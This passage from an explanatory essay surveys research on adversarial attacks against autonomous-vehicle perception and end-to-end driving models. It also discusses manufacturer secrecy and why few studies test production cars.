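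By the formula above, a vehicle traveling at 2 meters per second can stop in less than 30 centimeters. It has plenty of time to correct an error that would be serious at highway speed, but a sticker also stays in view for much longer, which could make the attack stronger. A result from such a platform could therefore understate or exaggerate the danger to a real car.

End-to-end driving has widened the gap between research and products. Tesla adopted it for FSD in 2024, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) excluded it from *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, their survey of 121 papers, as one of several "unusual" designs. They use published research to trace how an error passes from one module to the next. For example, a false lidar object can lead to a false track, then a predicted collision and finally hard braking.

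This method can reveal attacks that single-module tests miss. In the lidar example, placing a false object directly in front of the car may be too hard for an attacker, but a moving false object farther away can make the prediction software forecast a collision. However, the method requires modules with known functions, and when one network does most of the driving, there may be no separate prediction step to put in the diagram.

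Researchers have attacked end-to-end driving models for years, but mostly small ones. Seven of the 21 papers in Jamshidiyan Tehrani's survey attacked end-to-end models. One targeted DAVE-2, a research network that Nvidia published in 2016, and another targeted an extension of it. These attacks were run in simulators, where a false billboard could cause the model to steer the car off the road.

Recent work uses better models in much the same setup. *AD²* (2026) tests camera attacks on driving agents in CARLA. *Beyond Crash* (2026) includes a case in which the attacker has the model's weights or a similar model. Nobody outside Tesla is known to have either for FSD.

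These studies can show that end-to-end training does not remove the general weakness to adversarial examples, and how a small error in the planned path grows as the car moves. They do not test whether a much larger network, trained on a manufacturer's own fleet data and surrounded by its own safeguards, would respond in the same way. FSD and recent versions of openpilot are both systems of this kind, but outsiders could now test only openpilot.

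### What manufacturers test in private

Manufacturers may do more security testing than the public record shows. They have the model weights, cars, test tracks and customer recordings, so they could run nearly all the missing experiments more cheaply than a university. In markets that apply it, UN Regulation 155 requires them to test their protections. Mobileye said its newer cameras could handle McAfee's tape, which suggests some internal testing, but it published no data.

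Some company researchers do publish. Five Baidu Security employees co-wrote Shen's survey, and Keen Lab staff helped write the Tesla sticker paper. But companies publish only some of their results, and outsiders cannot tell how much they leave out or whether the unpublished results are better or worse.

Manufacturers also have a legitimate reason to withhold details of perception weaknesses. Unlike ordinary software flaws, these weaknesses may have no complete fix, so a detailed report could help attackers for as long as the cars remain on the road.

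Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reply that secrecy should not be mistaken for security, because nearly all the attacks they reviewed worked without inside knowledge of the wider driving system. However, most of those attacks needed full access to the neural network. In the sign tests, 28 of 30 attacks built on public models failed on closed cars, which supports the manufacturers' position. Secrecy apparently makes attacks harder, although it does not prevent them.

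A manufacturer can keep its model's weights secret and still publish test results. It could report how many kinds of sticker it tried, at what speeds, and how often the car left its lane, without publishing the sticker patterns. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weak reason to withhold success rates.

### Comparing the explanations

Research in other fields provides a rough check on these explanations. Shen and colleagues report that, in an earlier survey, all of the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system. Many speech products are also closed, so closed software alone does not stop researchers from testing whole systems. But drones and speakers are cheap, and a failed test rarely puts anyone in danger. This suggests that cost and danger matter more than closed software, although the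 comparison is imperfect because a whole-system test of a speech recognizer may need only a loudspeaker.

Cost, law and safety cannot fully explain why so few teams ran sign tests on production cars. Recording whether a dashboard displays a stop sign takes a rented car, a printer and an empty parking lot. It involves little danger and doesn't require bypassing access controls. Yet only two of the six earlier teams did it, and each tested just one car model. The most likely explanation is that reviewers accepted results on public models, so researchers had little to gain from a slow test that might fail.

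That last explanation is an inference, because none of these surveys asked researchers why they chose their targets. Zhang and colleagues questioned 15 specialists in autonomous vehicle security, but only about their method of drawing error chains.
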